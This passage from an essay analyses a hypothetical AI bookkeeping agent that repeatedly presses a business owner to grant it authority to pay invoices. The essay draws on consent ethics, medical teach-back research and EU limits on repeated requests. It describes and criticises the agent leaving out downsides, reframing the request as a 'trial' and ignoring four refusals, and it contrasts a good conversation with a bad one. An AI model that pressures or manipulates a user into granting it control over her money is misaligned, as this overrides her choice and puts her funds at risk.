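An agent can do well on all four questions and still make its owner suffer. It might send 50 messages, each with a new and relevant fact, a fair account of the drawbacks and an honest statement of why it was writing, and continue after the owner said yes if anything was still unclear. The owner could reasonably be annoyed. The questions are about what each message does, so a limit on the number of messages is still needed.

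### Marking the second, fourth and fifth messages

| Question | Second message: 24 hours a year | Fourth message: other firms | Fifth message: a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it add a fact or correct a stated error? | Yes, it corrects one | Yes, but the fact is weak evidence | No, unless she had missed her right to withdraw |
| Would the agent have gone on explaining after a yes? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
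| Does it include what speaks against the request? | No, but a correction hardly needs to | No | No |
| Could the agent disclose its choice without losing the effect? | Yes | Disputed | Probably not |

The second message does best, though it may not have corrected an error. "Hardly any time" is a matter of opinion, and six minutes a day may qualify. The agent could equally have said that each of the 600 invoices takes her 2.4 minutes, which sounds like very little. But it gave the daily figure along with the yearly one, and the owner said the task took more time than she had thought.

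Judges are most likely to disagree about the fourth message. One might say that knowing what similar firms do is useful, especially to an owner who has never used such an arrangement, and compare it to the patients' experiences that the older women were willing to hear. Another might reply that a patient's story describes how a treatment turned out, whereas this message reported only what other firms had agreed to. It counted firms that still use the agent, which left out any that quit after a bad experience. And if the agent had asked those firms in the same way, some of them may have agreed only on the fifth request. The second judge has the better argument, but the agent could fix the message by adding how many firms later withdrew the authority and how many had paid a false invoice.

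The fifth message looks worst, and whether it can be defended depends on what the owner knew. If she had forgotten that she could withdraw the authority, calling it a trial was a useful reminder. A judge can check whether the agent had mentioned that right before and whether she seemed to have overlooked it. It would also help to check whether the agent reminds users of the right after they agree, because an agent that mentions it only to people who are refusing is using it as a sales argument. Even if she needed the reminder, the message should have said that ending the trial wouldn't bring back money that had already gone out.

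The four answers shouldn't be added up into a score. Many honest advocates leave out the other side and stop talking once they have won, so bad answers to the second and third questions may show only that the agent was trying to persuade. A message is more troubling when it gives the person no new reason to agree and would lose its effect if the agent explained why it had chosen it. The fifth message probably fits this description, and the second clearly doesn't. Open nagging doesn't fit it because it works even when everyone can see it, so a judge must also look at how often the agent has asked.

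An auditor can answer the first and third questions reasonably well from a transcript alone, but not the other two. To find out what the agent does after a user agrees by mistake, the auditor could read the agent's instructions, or look up users who agreed while saying something false about the terms. To find out whether a framing still persuades users after disclosure, the company could show some users the original fifth message and others the same message with an added sentence explaining that the terms haven't changed. If far fewer people in the second group agreed, the judge who defended the word "trial" would have to concede.

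## Whether agreement reached this way counts as consent

Whether or not the fifth message was manipulative, the owner agreed, and the agent may pay her invoices only if her consent is valid. Philosophers disagree about whether framing can make consent invalid, even when a doctor asks only once and the patient accepts an operation because the doctor mentioned the survival rate and not the death rate.

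### Consent that depends on the wording

Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, argues that a patient's consent is irrelevant to whether a surgeon may operate if she agreed under one accurate description but would have refused under another that is just as informative. Her agreement suggests that she waived her right to be left alone, but the fact that she would have refused under the other description suggests that she kept it. Hanna finds it hard to believe that whether she waived this right could depend on how someone asked the question. He doesn't think having the relevant facts is enough, because a choice depends on more than the amount of information. If framing makes consent invalid, he concludes, we may have to reconsider whether consent waives rights at all.

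This conclusion protects the owner less than it seems to. If her agreement doesn't determine whether the agent may pay, that has to be decided on some other basis, most obviously her interests. The people who built the agent may already be convinced that letting it pay is good for her.

Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, replies that a tendency to reverse one's choice between equivalent descriptions doesn't by itself invalidate consent. In a note, he quotes Hanna's principle that consent is insufficiently informed if the person would refuse under a more informative description. Under that principle, the refusal matters because it shows that the person lacked information, which a reversal between two equally informative descriptions doesn't show.

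Gelinas allows for two problems that could affect the owner. Manipulation can invalidate consent even if the description was adequate. The description may also be inadequate if the person asking for consent knows that its wording reliably leaves people with a poorer understanding than another wording would. For example, a patient might take "90% survive" to mean "at least 90% survive". The word "trial" would have the same fault if owners regularly took it to mean that the terms had changed.

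Cohen (2013), in *Nudging and Informed Consent*, would sometimes let doctors steer patients towards the treatment that is better for them. He concedes that this can improperly exploit people's weaknesses, but thinks it often lets doctors help patients while respecting their autonomy. As Chwang reports the argument, informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception, and a doctor who quotes the success rate neither coerces nor deceives. The argument adds that the patient's agreement is her actual preference, while the refusal she would have given under another wording is only hypothetical.

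Chwang answers the second point with a patient who agrees to an operation without knowing its risks. Her agreement is also actual and her informed refusal hypothetical, yet bioethicists generally hold that her consent is invalid. Against the first point, Blumenthal-Barby (2013), in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, imagines a doctor who yells at a patient until she chooses one treatment over another. He deceives nobody but still acts wrongly. Cohen might say that yelling is a kind of coercion, but that would be harder to say of five polite messages. Still, the doctor and the bookkeeping agent both continue until they get the answer they want.

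### Treating framing like ignorance

Chwang accepts that ignorance often doesn't invalidate consent. Someone who buys a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists get hurt has still validly agreed to the sale. So has someone who buys it because the seller mentioned the 90% of riders who are satisfied and not the 10% who aren't. Surgery is different, he suggests, because more is at stake and patients can't easily find out what doctors know. Chwang argues that these reasons for doctors to inform patients are equally reasons to deal with framing effects, since a patient who can't reason consistently about an operation is less likely to choose autonomously, just as an ignorant one is. This is a good reply to Gelinas, because a patient's reversal may be a defect in how she chose even if it reveals no missing information.

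The bookkeeping agent is closer to the surgeon than to the bicycle seller. The owner would be giving it control of her bank account, and far more money is at stake than in the sale of a bicycle. It also has more detailed information about the accounts than she does, and she relies on it for advice.

Chwang rejects three simple remedies. One is to ask whether the patient would have agreed if she had been immune to framing effects. We have no practical way to find out, and an operation ordinarily needs her actual consent, not a guess about it. (In an emergency, a guess may have to do.)

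Another remedy, which Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp favour, is to give the patient all the relevant descriptions. But she may stick with the one she hears first, and then "90% survival, 10% mortality" and "10% mortality, 90% survival" are two new framings. The word "survival" alone may also make a pessimist more hopeful than she would want to be. So even if the agent had put all its descriptions in one message, they might still have influenced the owner's answer.

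The third remedy is to find a neutral description, such as a pie chart. Chwang replies that a chart is only another framing, and that a patient might respond differently if someone swapped its colours. He also imagines two patients who would refuse the operation if told the mortality rate but agree if shown the chart. Perhaps only one of them really wants the operation, so we can't rely on any single description to bring out what every patient wants.

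Chwang instead proposes debiasing, which means removing the framing effect so that the patient would give the same answer under any description. A doctor could explain that the two figures are equivalent and that people tend to respond to them differently. Chwang cites a study in which advice to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects. In another, the effects disappeared from medical decisions when people filled in a short questionnaire that asked for the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment and the information that had mattered most to them.

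He doesn't demand that doctors remove every bias, just as they needn't tell patients every fact. If a patient is still biased after her doctor has honestly tried to correct it, her consent may be invalid if consent is meant to secure rational decisions, but the attempt may be enough if consent is meant to give people a reasonable chance to opt out. The bookkeeping agent does badly by either standard, because it didn't try to correct any bias and the owner had already opted out four times.

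### The case for accepting the yes

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (Director, 2024) argues that trivial influences affect our consent all the time without making it invalid. We are more likely to make plans with friends when we're in a good mood, and someone may agree to sex partly because of how the other person smells. It would be absurd for a waiter to refuse to bring a customer the salad she ordered because she would have chosen the steak if he had mentioned it. Director also holds that competent adults have a right to be inconsistent, and that discounting their choices for this reason already means siding with paternalism.

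On this view, framing doesn't invalidate a patient's consent, just as it doesn't invalidate a house sale, where the stakes are also high and the estate agent knows more than the customer. A doctor who steers a patient towards a bad treatment fails in a duty to benefit her, but Director treats that failure as a separate wrong.

The example of the waiter isn't quite parallel, because the steak is a different option. A customer who switches to it has learned something and needn't be inconsistent, whereas the patient would change her answer about the same operation. The appeal to anti-paternalism is stronger. If the owner now says she wants the authority, it would be condescending for the agent to reply that she is too easily swayed to know what she wants.

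Director also doubts that debiasing works, and quotes a later book by Blumenthal-Barby that finds little evidence that teaching people about biases removes those biases. That is a reason not to rely on explaining framing effects to patients. It counts less against the questionnaire, which makes people write down both sides without teaching them about biases.

### What four refusals add

Hanna's patient heard the question in only one form, whereas the owner turned down the authority under four descriptions before she agreed to it. This makes her agreement look more doubtful than the patient's, but she also learned things along the way. *Physicians' framing and recommendations. Are they nudging?*, a 2018 comment in the Journal of Medical Ethics, reports William Simkulet's view that framing can be rational persuasion because it may improve a patient's understanding, and replies that it may also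 violate the requirements of informed consent. Either could be true of the owner. She might have changed her mind because she now knew about the 24 hours and the late fees, or because of the word "trial".

Repetition also raises the question of whether she agreed voluntarily. If she said yes only to stop the messages, her consent could be defective even if every message had described the authority perfectly. Director thinks people can put pressure on us without undermining our consent, and five polite messages that she could have ignored probably wouldn't invalidate it on their own. Fifty messages might, or an agent that blocked her other work until she replied.

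Director's defence of framing fits this case less well in two respects. It relies partly on the fact that a doctor has to describe the operation somehow, and so can't avoid influencing the patient. The agent also had to describe the authority somehow when it first asked, but it didn't have to ask a fifth time. And Director defends steering a patient only towards what she herself wants. If autonomy depends on whether a choice fits a person's own desires, Director accepts that steering her away from what she thinks is good for her would undermine her consent. The owner had told the agent that she likes to see money before it leaves, and the agent steered her away from that. (If autonomy depends instead on how she came to have her desires, Director considers framing too weak an influence to matter.)

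The right to be inconsistent also applies to the owner's refusals. If an agent accepts her later agreement because competent adults may decide on trivial grounds, it should have accepted her first refusal for the same reason.

Sun (2025), however, argues in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* that the standards for giving consent should be high and those for withdrawing it low, because acting on someone's body without her consent violates her autonomy, while holding back after she has agreed isn't a comparable wrong. Sun discusses a woman who asked her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she was too afraid to jump. At the edge she told him repeatedly not to push her, while he kept urging her to jump, and eventually he pushed her. Although she was glad afterwards, Sun argues that he wronged her because she had withdrawn her consent.

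Sun discusses only consent concerning the body and thinks different rules may apply to property. Her point about risk still seems to apply to the invoices. The agent spends the owner's money without permission if it wrongly treats a yes as valid, and the owner keeps spending six minutes a day on approvals if it wrongly doubts one.

Unlike her consent, the owner's refusal doesn't have to hold under every description, because it gives nobody permission to do anything. Her refusals may have depended on wording too, since she agreed once the agent said "trial". But an agent would misuse Hanna's argument if it claimed that the owner's no was therefore just as unreliable as her yes, and kept rewording the request.

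### Choices that hold across framings

Economists face a related problem when judging what is good for people whose choices change with the framing. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose counting option A as clearly better for a person than option B only if she never chooses B when both are available. If she chooses A under some framings and B under others, their criterion does not rank the two.

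To apply it, we have to separate an option from its framing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice for her. A car is red whoever chooses it, so its colour is part of the option. The order in which a dealer showed her the cars would not carry over to someone else's choice, so it is part of the framing. By this test, the word "trial" changed only the framing.

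Bernheim and Rangel also treat what a person knows as part of the choice she faces, so the owner's first refusal doesn't strictly conflict with her final yes, because she knew less at the time. To find out whether the wording made the difference, the agent would have to show her the original description again now that she knows more. She should still agree if she was persuaded by what she had learned, but she may not if she was persuaded by the word "trial".

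In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show why the less favourable description makes the better test. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If a default only ever draws people towards itself, the 40% who opted in would have allowed it either way, and the 35% who opted out would have refused either way. These consistent choosers make up 75% of customers, and 53% of them (40 out of 75) want the company to have their data. The other 25% follow the default, so their choices don't reveal what they want.

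An owner who agrees to a proposal described as a "trial" may be willing to accept it under the earlier description too, or she may be agreeing because of the word. If she rereads the description she once refused and still agrees, there is less reason to suspect that the wording led her to agree.

The same reasoning would help a company interpret a randomized test of the word "trial". Suppose 50% of users agreed when the terms were called a trial, and 20% agreed when the same terms were described plainly. If the word put no one off, three in five of those who agreed to the trial would have refused the plain version. The company wouldn't know which users these were, and some of them might still want the arrangement they agreed to. In Goldin and Reck's data on workplace pensions, sensitivity to the default was strongly associated with wanting to enrol.

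### Checking the owner's yes

When the owner says yes on a Monday, the agent could hold off paying anything and send her this message:

"You have agreed to let me pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros without asking you first, and you can withdraw that authority at any time. These are the terms you turned down before. You would not see each payment before it is made, and withdrawing the authority would not recover money already paid on a false invoice. I will start only if you tell me on Thursday that you still want this. Otherwise I will keep asking you to approve each invoice, and I will not raise this again."

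The first sentence describes the authority as the agent did when she first refused it. The third gives the case against it, which the agent had left out of all five messages. The case for the authority is left out because she has already heard it several times.

The delay tests whether her yes depended on the conversation. Dolinski's experiment with students suggests that a few days can make a difference, but he varied the delay before a request, not after a yes, so three days is only a guess at the right length. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices alone can't show whether people judge better in the moment or at a distance. The delay therefore shows only whether she still wants the authority when nobody is asking her for it, not what she truly wants.

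Without the promise not to raise the matter again, a tired owner might confirm just to get some peace. For a larger commitment, the agent could add Chwang's questionnaire and ask her to write down what she would gain and lose and what mattered most to her.

If the owner writes on Thursday that she still wants the authority, the agent has much better evidence than it had on Monday. She could still be wrong. Goldin and Reck's method fails if people make the same mistake under every framing, as the owner would if she believed that her bank refunds payments on false invoices. A teach-back question could reveal that mistake. Goldin and Reck also note that the order in which people see the framings may affect their choice. Someone who agreed on Monday may confirm on Thursday because she feels committed, like the students in Cialdini's study who turned up at seven in the morning.

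If she declines or says nothing, the agent carries on as before. Hanna would presumably say that her yes on Monday had never settled anything, while Director would presumably say that she had given valid consent and then withdrawn it. On either view, the agent isn't allowed to pay. Because it paid nothing between Monday and Thursday, it doesn't need to know which of them is right.

### What the check costs

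With a delay of three working days, the owner spends about 18 minutes on approvals and pays up to 15 euros in late fees, which average five euros per working day. A false invoice for 4,900 euros would cost her far more. The check would make less sense for a request that is minor or easy to undo, such as changing the order in which the agent lists her invoices, or for an offer that expires the same evening. She also wouldn't need it if she had come back unprompted and asked for the authority.

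Some owners who want the authority will forget to confirm it. Others will be irritated at having to say yes twice, and Director's objection to paternalism supports their complaint. An agent that states the case against the arrangement may also put off someone who would have been happy with it. Chwang's argument about neutral descriptions applies here, since a discouraging description is no more likely than an encouraging one to reveal what a person really wants. The check is deliberately biased towards no, and Sun's asymmetry justifies that bias.

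This check works much better on an early yes than on a late one. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, 81% of the yeses to a second request came from people who wanted the arrangement or would if they understood it, compared with 5% of the yeses to a fourth. Suppose these people confirm with probability 0.9 and opponents with probability 0.1. Their share then rises to 97% of confirmed yeses to the second request, but only to 32% of those to the fourth. If the plain wording and the delay reduced the opponents' probability of confirming to 0.02, the 32% would become 70%. If opponents felt committed to their first answer, it could be lower than 32%. An agent therefore can't ask as often as it likes and rely on the check to remove the unwanted yeses.

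### How the check could become more pressure

An agent that aims only for agreement could easily turn the check into a sixth message. It could write "Just confirming our trial!" with a large "yes" button, or send reminders until Thursday. If the owner declined, it could reply that she had already agreed and ask what had changed, so that she would have to justify a position she had held all along.

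Two rules would prevent most of this. The agent should send the check only once, after a yes, and treat any answer other than a clear confirmation as final. It should never send the check after a refusal, because asking whether a no "holds across framings" is another way of asking the original question again.

A company could also test several wordings of the check on its users and keep the one that most of them confirm. Each owner would get a single calm message, but the company would have chosen it for the same reason that the agent chose "trial". The company can avoid this by having the agent copy word for word the description the owner first refused, and by having someone write the case against before the agent makes its first request.

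## What to do after a refusal

A late yes is hard to interpret because the owner may have given it just to end the conversation. The agent can avoid most of that difficulty by responding well to her first no. It needs to work out what kind of no she gave, make sure she understood the request, correct any error once, record her answer, and go back to the invoices. Medicine offers the most useful models because doctors often see capable adults refuse something the doctor thinks is good for them.

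### What kind of no it is

If the owner writes, "No, I'd be stuck with this until the end of the year," the agent may correct her, because she could withdraw the authority on any day. If she writes that she likes to see money before it leaves, there is nothing to correct, and the agent may only acknowledge her answer. A refusal based on risk can contain both a judgement and a factual claim. She is entitled to judge that the agent would sooner or later pay a false invoice, but if she says that a tenth of her invoices are false, the agent can check that against her accounts.

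If a user says "not now", the agent should drop the matter, and may return to it on a date she names. In *Use of presumptive recommendations and other strategies to encourage HPV vaccine uptake*, a survey of US health professionals, 70% said they offered hesitant parents the vaccine on another day. That suits a parent who is about to travel, but "not now" can also be a polite way of saying never. A user doesn't have to give reasons for refusing. If she gives none, the agent may tell her where to find the terms but should say nothing more.

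The owner may also ignore the request and ask about something else. Opel and colleagues counted parents who stayed silent or moved on as having accepted when they coded their films of vaccine discussions. That may be reasonable when the doctor is in the room and the parent can still object. But an owner who doesn't respond to a message may not have read it, so the agent has to treat her silence as a no.

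If a refusal could mean more than one thing, the agent should choose the interpretation that permits it to say the least. Otherwise it could treat almost any refusal as a lack of information. Doctors may do this too. *Confronting Patients’ Refusal to Undergo Treatment* surveyed Lithuanian physicians, who rated insufficient information as the most important factor in refusals and a long wait as the least important. Yet in studies of emergency patients, a long wait was the second most common reason for leaving hospital against medical advice. The settings differ, so the doctors may have been right about their own patients, but more information wouldn't have helped the emergency patients who left because of the wait.

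### Why the agent shouldn't demand a reason

Asking the owner "why not?" to find out which kind of no she means implies that she needs a reason to keep control of her own money. She doesn't, and any reason she gives becomes something to argue with, as in the dump-and-chase technique. Opel and colleagues even coded a doctor's offer to answer questions as mild pressing if its purpose was to change the parent's mind.

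There is a serious case for asking, though. Mills, Blazeby and colleagues (2014), in *Training recruiters to randomized trials to facilitate recruitment and informed consent*, compared three British trials that assigned treatments at random. Many patients already preferred one treatment, which gave them a reason not to join. In ProtecT, a trial of treatments for prostate cancer, nurses were trained to ask why patients preferred a treatment and then present the other side. Of the 74 men who stated a preference, 50 (68%) joined. In the other two trials, recruiters had no such training and often accepted a preference at once, and none of the 22 patients with a preference joined.

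Some of these conversations corrected mistakes. One man dreaded radiotherapy because his brother-in-law had lost his teeth and hearing after treatment for throat cancer. The nurse agreed that radiation can affect surrounding tissue, but explained that he had a different cancer and his teeth wouldn't fall out. If she had accepted his preference without asking about it, he would have kept that fear.

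Other replies were closer to pressing. When a man said he would stick to having his cancer monitored, the nurse asked how he would cope mentally with knowing it was still there. He kept to his choice. Conversations continued until the nurse was satisfied that a man was either undecided enough to join or knew enough to choose for himself. The nurse therefore decided when a preference was good enough.

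The gap between 68% and zero probably overstates what the training achieved, because the trials involved different illnesses, treatments and staff. Mills and colleagues also didn't test whether the men who joined understood more than those who didn't. And a man with cancer has to decide how to deal with it, whereas the owner can leave everything as it is.

An exchange in one of the other trials shows how awkward the question can be. An oncologist asked a patient why they preferred the non-surgical treatment. The patient didn't feel able to give a serious reason but, when asked again, said they didn't want the cutting. The oncologist accepted this. It was a perfectly good reason, but someone more determined might have made the patient feel that it wasn't good enough.

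A larger experiment gives little reason to expect that training clinicians in how to respond to refusals will turn those refusals into agreement. Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*, randomly assigned 24 clinics to their usual practice or a two-stage method. Clinicians using the method began by assuming that the child would have the vaccines. If a parent resisted, they switched to motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for changing. Among 937 children whose parents had negative views of vaccines, 22% in the trained clinics received every vaccine on time, compared with 18% in the others. That difference could easily have arisen by chance. Results were better in Washington than in Colorado, so the method may work in some places, but the trial found no overall benefit.

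Instead of asking "why not?", the agent can get much of the same value by reading what the owner has already written and by asking everyone a question about the terms.

### Checking understanding, not agreement

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them in *Decision making and consent* to check whether patients have understood the information they received, even when the patients agree. It says a further check may be reasonable if a patient's choice seems out of character or inconsistent with the patient's values. Doctors mustn't assume that a patient lacks the capacity to decide just because they think the decision unwise. The owner's refusal fits everything she has told the agent about how she likes to handle money, so it gives the agent no reason for a further check.

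The simplest way to treat everyone alike is to ask the comprehension question before they answer the request. If the agent questions only people who refuse, refusing takes more effort than agreeing, and the agent will miss an owner who says yes by mistake. An owner who refuses before answering the question should be free to ignore it, and her refusal still counts.

In the invoice case, a good question for the agent to ask is, "I want to make sure I explained this properly. If you gave me the authority and a 3,000-euro invoice arrived tonight, when would you first see it?" The correct answer is after the agent had paid it. The owner can give that answer whether or not she likes the idea, and it may be why she refuses. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) recommends that clinicians begin the same way,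 by taking responsibility for the explanation.

A bad question would be, "To show that you have understood, can you tell me how the authority would save you time and money?" The user can answer it only by making the agent's case. If she replies that it wouldn't be worth the risk, she seems not to have understood the authority, although she may have.

The evidence on such checks is encouraging but modest. Seely and colleagues describe a trial by Aaron Fink and others in which some surgical patients had to repeat back essential information when they were ready to sign the consent form. These patients scored 71.4% on a questionnaire of about 25 questions, compared with 68.2% for patients who had no such check, a difference of less than one correct answer. Even the patients who repeated the information got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. A more intensive method did better in a study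 of spinal surgery, in which patients took a true-or-false test, received corrections and discussed what they knew with a nurse by telephone. They still knew more than other patients six months after the operation.

Fink's patients were about to agree, and both studies measured knowledge, so they don't show whether a check helps people who refuse or how often it changes anyone's decision. They do suggest that one right answer doesn't prove the owner understands everything, so the agent's question should cover whatever could hurt her most.

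People also overestimate how often they check. In a 2019 study that Seely and colleagues cite, trainee doctors believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time. Training raised actual use to 53%. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants understood, and most did so by asking whether participants had any questions. Someone who has missed an important point may not know to ask about it. Software can ask every user a question that tests understanding, but the company should check the transcripts to confirm that it does.

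### Correcting one error

To the owner who thinks she would be stuck until the end of the year, the agent could write:

"You could withdraw the authority at any time, which would stop later payments but not recover money I had already paid. Your answer is still no, so I will keep asking you to approve each invoice. Late approvals may still lead to fees, which came to 1,200 euros last year. You don't need to reply."

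The warning about lost money makes the authority less attractive, but the correction would mislead her without it. The GMC doesn't let doctors withhold information because a patient might then refuse, and it says they should usually mention any risk of serious harm, however unlikely.

The agent includes the sentence about fees so that she knows what her refusal may cost. Seely and colleagues list the risks of refusing treatment among the things a doctor must disclose, citing the Californian case *Truman v. Thomas* (1980). One sentence is enough, because adding three more examples of late invoices would turn the correction into another argument for the authority.

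The message also makes no new request. If it ended with "Shall I start today?", the owner couldn't take in the correction without having to refuse again.

A drawback of this restraint is that some people who refuse only because of an error won't bother to come back after the agent corrects it. A separate, later request may be justified for them, within the limits described in the next section.

If the owner refuses because she has misunderstood something, the agent should explain once, then stop unless she asks for more or faces serious harm. Teach-back normally continues until the patient gets the answer right, and the agent should likewise keep explaining before it acts on a mistaken yes. It should stop sooner after a mistaken no because that usually does the owner far less harm.

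### Recording the no and going back to work

Doctors have to document refusals as well as consent. According to *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent*, US professional bodies recommend recording the treatment offered, the risks of forgoing it, the patient's reasons and their capacity to decide. *The Vaccine That Was Never Mentioned* cautions that a signed refusal form doesn't by itself show that a meaningful conversation took place.

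A record of a refusal can also leave out how much persuasion came before it. In *Power, autonomy, and the construction of the ‘difficult patient’*, a study of maternity staff in Kenya and Ghana, one provider described writing in the folder that a woman had declined all explanations, sometimes after "several minutes or hours of talking". Staff kept such records partly to protect themselves.

After a refusal, the agent should record the exact words of its request, the owner's answer, any correction it made, and how many times it has asked. It should include her reasons only if she volunteered them. Any other program that works on her accounts needs access to this record. Otherwise, that program may make the same request the next day without anyone intending to press her. The company shouldn't use the record to write a more persuasive request.

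After the user refuses, the agent should do its existing job as well as before. If it began sending her invoices for approval one by one instead of together, approving them would take her longer each day, and she might give in to save time. The agent also should not ask her business partner to overrule her. *Malpractice Claims and Ethical Issues in Prison Health Care Related to Consent* sets a similar rule for doctors, who must not become coercive after a capable patient refuses or ask the patient's legal representatives to consent instead.

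### A good conversation and a bad one

Both of the following conversations are inventions. The owner has the same preference and the same misunderstanding in each.

| Stage | Good conversation | Bad conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent describes the authority, the right to withdraw it and the danger of a false invoice. It asks when she would first see a 3,000-euro invoice that arrived tonight. | The agent writes, "I can take invoices off your hands and end your late fees. Shall I start today?" |
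| Refusal | She replies, "After you had paid it, so no. I like to see money before it leaves, and I'd be stuck with this until the end of the year." | She replies, "No. I like to see money before it leaves, and I'd be stuck with this until the end of the year." |
| Response | The agent sends the correction quoted above. | The agent writes, "Good news, you can stop whenever you like! So shall I start today?" |
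| What follows | She doesn't reply. The agent records a no. | She repeats that she wants to see each payment. The agent asks, "Why? Think how much time and money this would save you." |
| Next morning | The agent writes, "Three invoices are waiting for you. One is due today." | The agent writes, "One invoice is due today. With the authority, you wouldn't have to deal with it." |

In the good conversation, the owner passes the comprehension check and refuses in the same sentence. Her answer also shows that one question isn't enough to check her understanding, since she understands how payments would work but not how she could end the arrangement. The agent corrects that point and doesn't try to change her preference. Her refusal still stands when she doesn't reply, because the agent told her she didn't need to.

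In the bad conversation, the agent also makes a true correction, but it leaves out the money she couldn't get back and treats her mistake as her only reason for refusing. When she repeats her other reason, the agent asks her to defend it. The first sentence of the next morning's reminder is useful, but the second repeats the request. If the agent added that second sentence whenever she was about to miss a due date, and she missed as many as last year, she would receive 30 more requests in a year.

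### Warnings and requests

The agent sometimes has to write again after the owner refuses. Her refusal answers a request, but it doesn't always mean she knows about the danger the agent warned her of. The agent may therefore have good reason to repeat a warning when it has none to repeat a request. Once she knows about the danger, the warning has served its purpose, whatever she decides.

Suppose the firm's fire insurance will lapse at midnight unless the owner approves an 800-euro invoice. The agent should tell her at once and try another channel if she doesn't seem to have read the message. It may also strongly recommend that she approve this invoice. *Talking with Parents about Vaccines*, from the US public health agency CDC, advises clinicians to strongly recommend vaccination when parents aren't ready to vaccinate. The GMC also permits recommendations if doctors explain their reasons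 and don't press patients to accept. If the owner replies that she has already changed insurers, the agent should stop warning her. None of its warnings should mention the standing authority, which she has already refused.

In an emergency, the GMC lets doctors go beyond what a patient agreed to, but this doesn't entitle the agent to pay an invoice that the owner has just told it not to pay. What to do is less clear if the agent can't reach her. The GMC advises doctors to discuss foreseeable emergencies in advance, and the agent could similarly ask the owner, when she sets it up, what to do if an urgent bill arrives while she is away. It should then follow her decision.

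The law can require the agent's company to warn her more than once. If her country requires an annual notice about payment fraud, the company should send it, whatever she has said about the authority. The notice shouldn't contain a button that grants the authority, unless the law also requires one. *The Vaccine That Was Never Mentioned* makes a related distinction. Its sources support recording that a patient heard about the consequences of refusing, but they establish no uniform legal duty to offer a vaccine again. A company that claims the law requires it to repeat a request should be able to cite the rule.

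If the owner asks, "What other reasons are there to do it?", she has reopened the subject, and refusing to answer would be unhelpful. The agent should give its best remaining arguments along with the serious ones against, and admit what it doesn't know. It shouldn't save arguments for later messages or end by asking for a decision, because she asked for one answer and can ask for another if she wants it. A rhetorical question such as "Why on earth would I do that?" is probably a refusal.

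A refusal can also make a task impossible. Suppose she asks the agent to pay every invoice on time during two weeks when she will be out of contact, but won't let it pay anything without her approval. The agent has to tell her it can't do both. It could suggest that she approve the known invoices before she leaves, name a colleague to approve the rest, or accept some late fees. Similarly, under the GMC's guidance, a doctor who refuses a patient's request for unsuitable treatment explains why and explores other options.

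If a user refuses to let an agent approve invoices while she is away for two weeks, then asks for the same task again, the agent may repeat its explanation of what it can't do without that authority. It should answer honestly about what it can do whether or not she grants the authority. It should also be able to name the step that needs her permission, which here is approving invoices that arrive while nobody can reach her. In an ordinary week she can approve them herself, so "I can't do my job without this authority" would be false.

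## Setting a limit on asking again

After the owner refuses, the agent needs a rule for whether and when it may ask her again. EU law limits how often the largest online companies may repeat certain requests, and EU lawmakers are working on a similar limit for cookie banners. Neither limit covers a request to pay invoices, but their drafters had to settle questions that the agent's designers also face, such as when two requests count as the same.

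### The one-year limit for gatekeepers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a person's consent to combine her data from different services, use data from one service in another that it provides separately, or sign her in to another service in order to combine her data. It also needs consent to use her data from other companies' sites and apps for advertising. If she refuses or later withdraws her consent, the gatekeeper may not repeat the request for the same purpose "more than once within a period of one year".

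Taken literally, this allows one repeat, so a person who refuses in January could get the same request again in February. On a stricter reading, the gatekeeper can't ask her again for a year. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, seem to favour the stricter reading in their October 2025 draft guidelines. They tell gatekeepers not to present even a "slightly modified" request, such as one with different wording, within the same year if it concerns the same processing and essentially the same purposes. Under such a rule, the bookkeeping agent couldn't have repeated its request in any of its last four messages, though it could still have told the owner about the 24 hours.

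In the draft, the year begins when a person actively agrees or refuses. If she closes the request without choosing, the gatekeeper can't use her data but may keep asking until she decides. It must let her postpone the decision where appropriate and must not unduly influence her. This exception is still generous to the gatekeeper, because someone who closes the same box every morning for a month has arguably given her answer, but her year without requests hasn't started. The draft also requires neutral design, which should at least stop a gatekeeper from hiding the button for refusing.

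Gatekeepers may store a record of someone's refusal, because they need it to respect her choice. If she is signed in, they can keep the record in her account settings, where it applies on all her devices. If she isn't, they should normally store a marker that is the same for everyone who refused and can't identify her. They may ask again if she deletes the marker or switches to another device.

These details could still change. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026, and they were still a draft when the European Law Blog published *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* some time after July 2026.

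The draft also cites older EDPB guidance on social media, which uses the term "continuous prompting" for pushing users to give up more data by asking repeatedly. The EDPB considers consent obtained this way neither free nor specific. The term covers repeated requests for new purposes as well as old ones, so a platform can't avoid the criticism by changing what it asks for.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say platforms that let users choose how their content is selected should present the options equally and respect the answer. If a user picks the option that doesn't rely on profiling, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile her. Similarly, the bookkeeping agent could avoid gathering arguments for its next attempt while the owner's refusal stands.

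### Which chatbots the limit covers

The Digital Markets Act can cover virtual assistants, which it defines as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Many AI agents fit this description. But Article 5(2) binds only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only for the services listed in its designation decision. It also applies only to the uses of personal data described above.

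Suppose the Commission has listed a gatekeeper's search engine, and the company's chatbot asks a user to let it combine her conversations with her search history. She refuses. If the chatbot then offers her "more helpful answers" by combining the same data, it is repeating the refused request. This holds even if the Commission hasn't listed the chatbot, because the search data come from a listed service.

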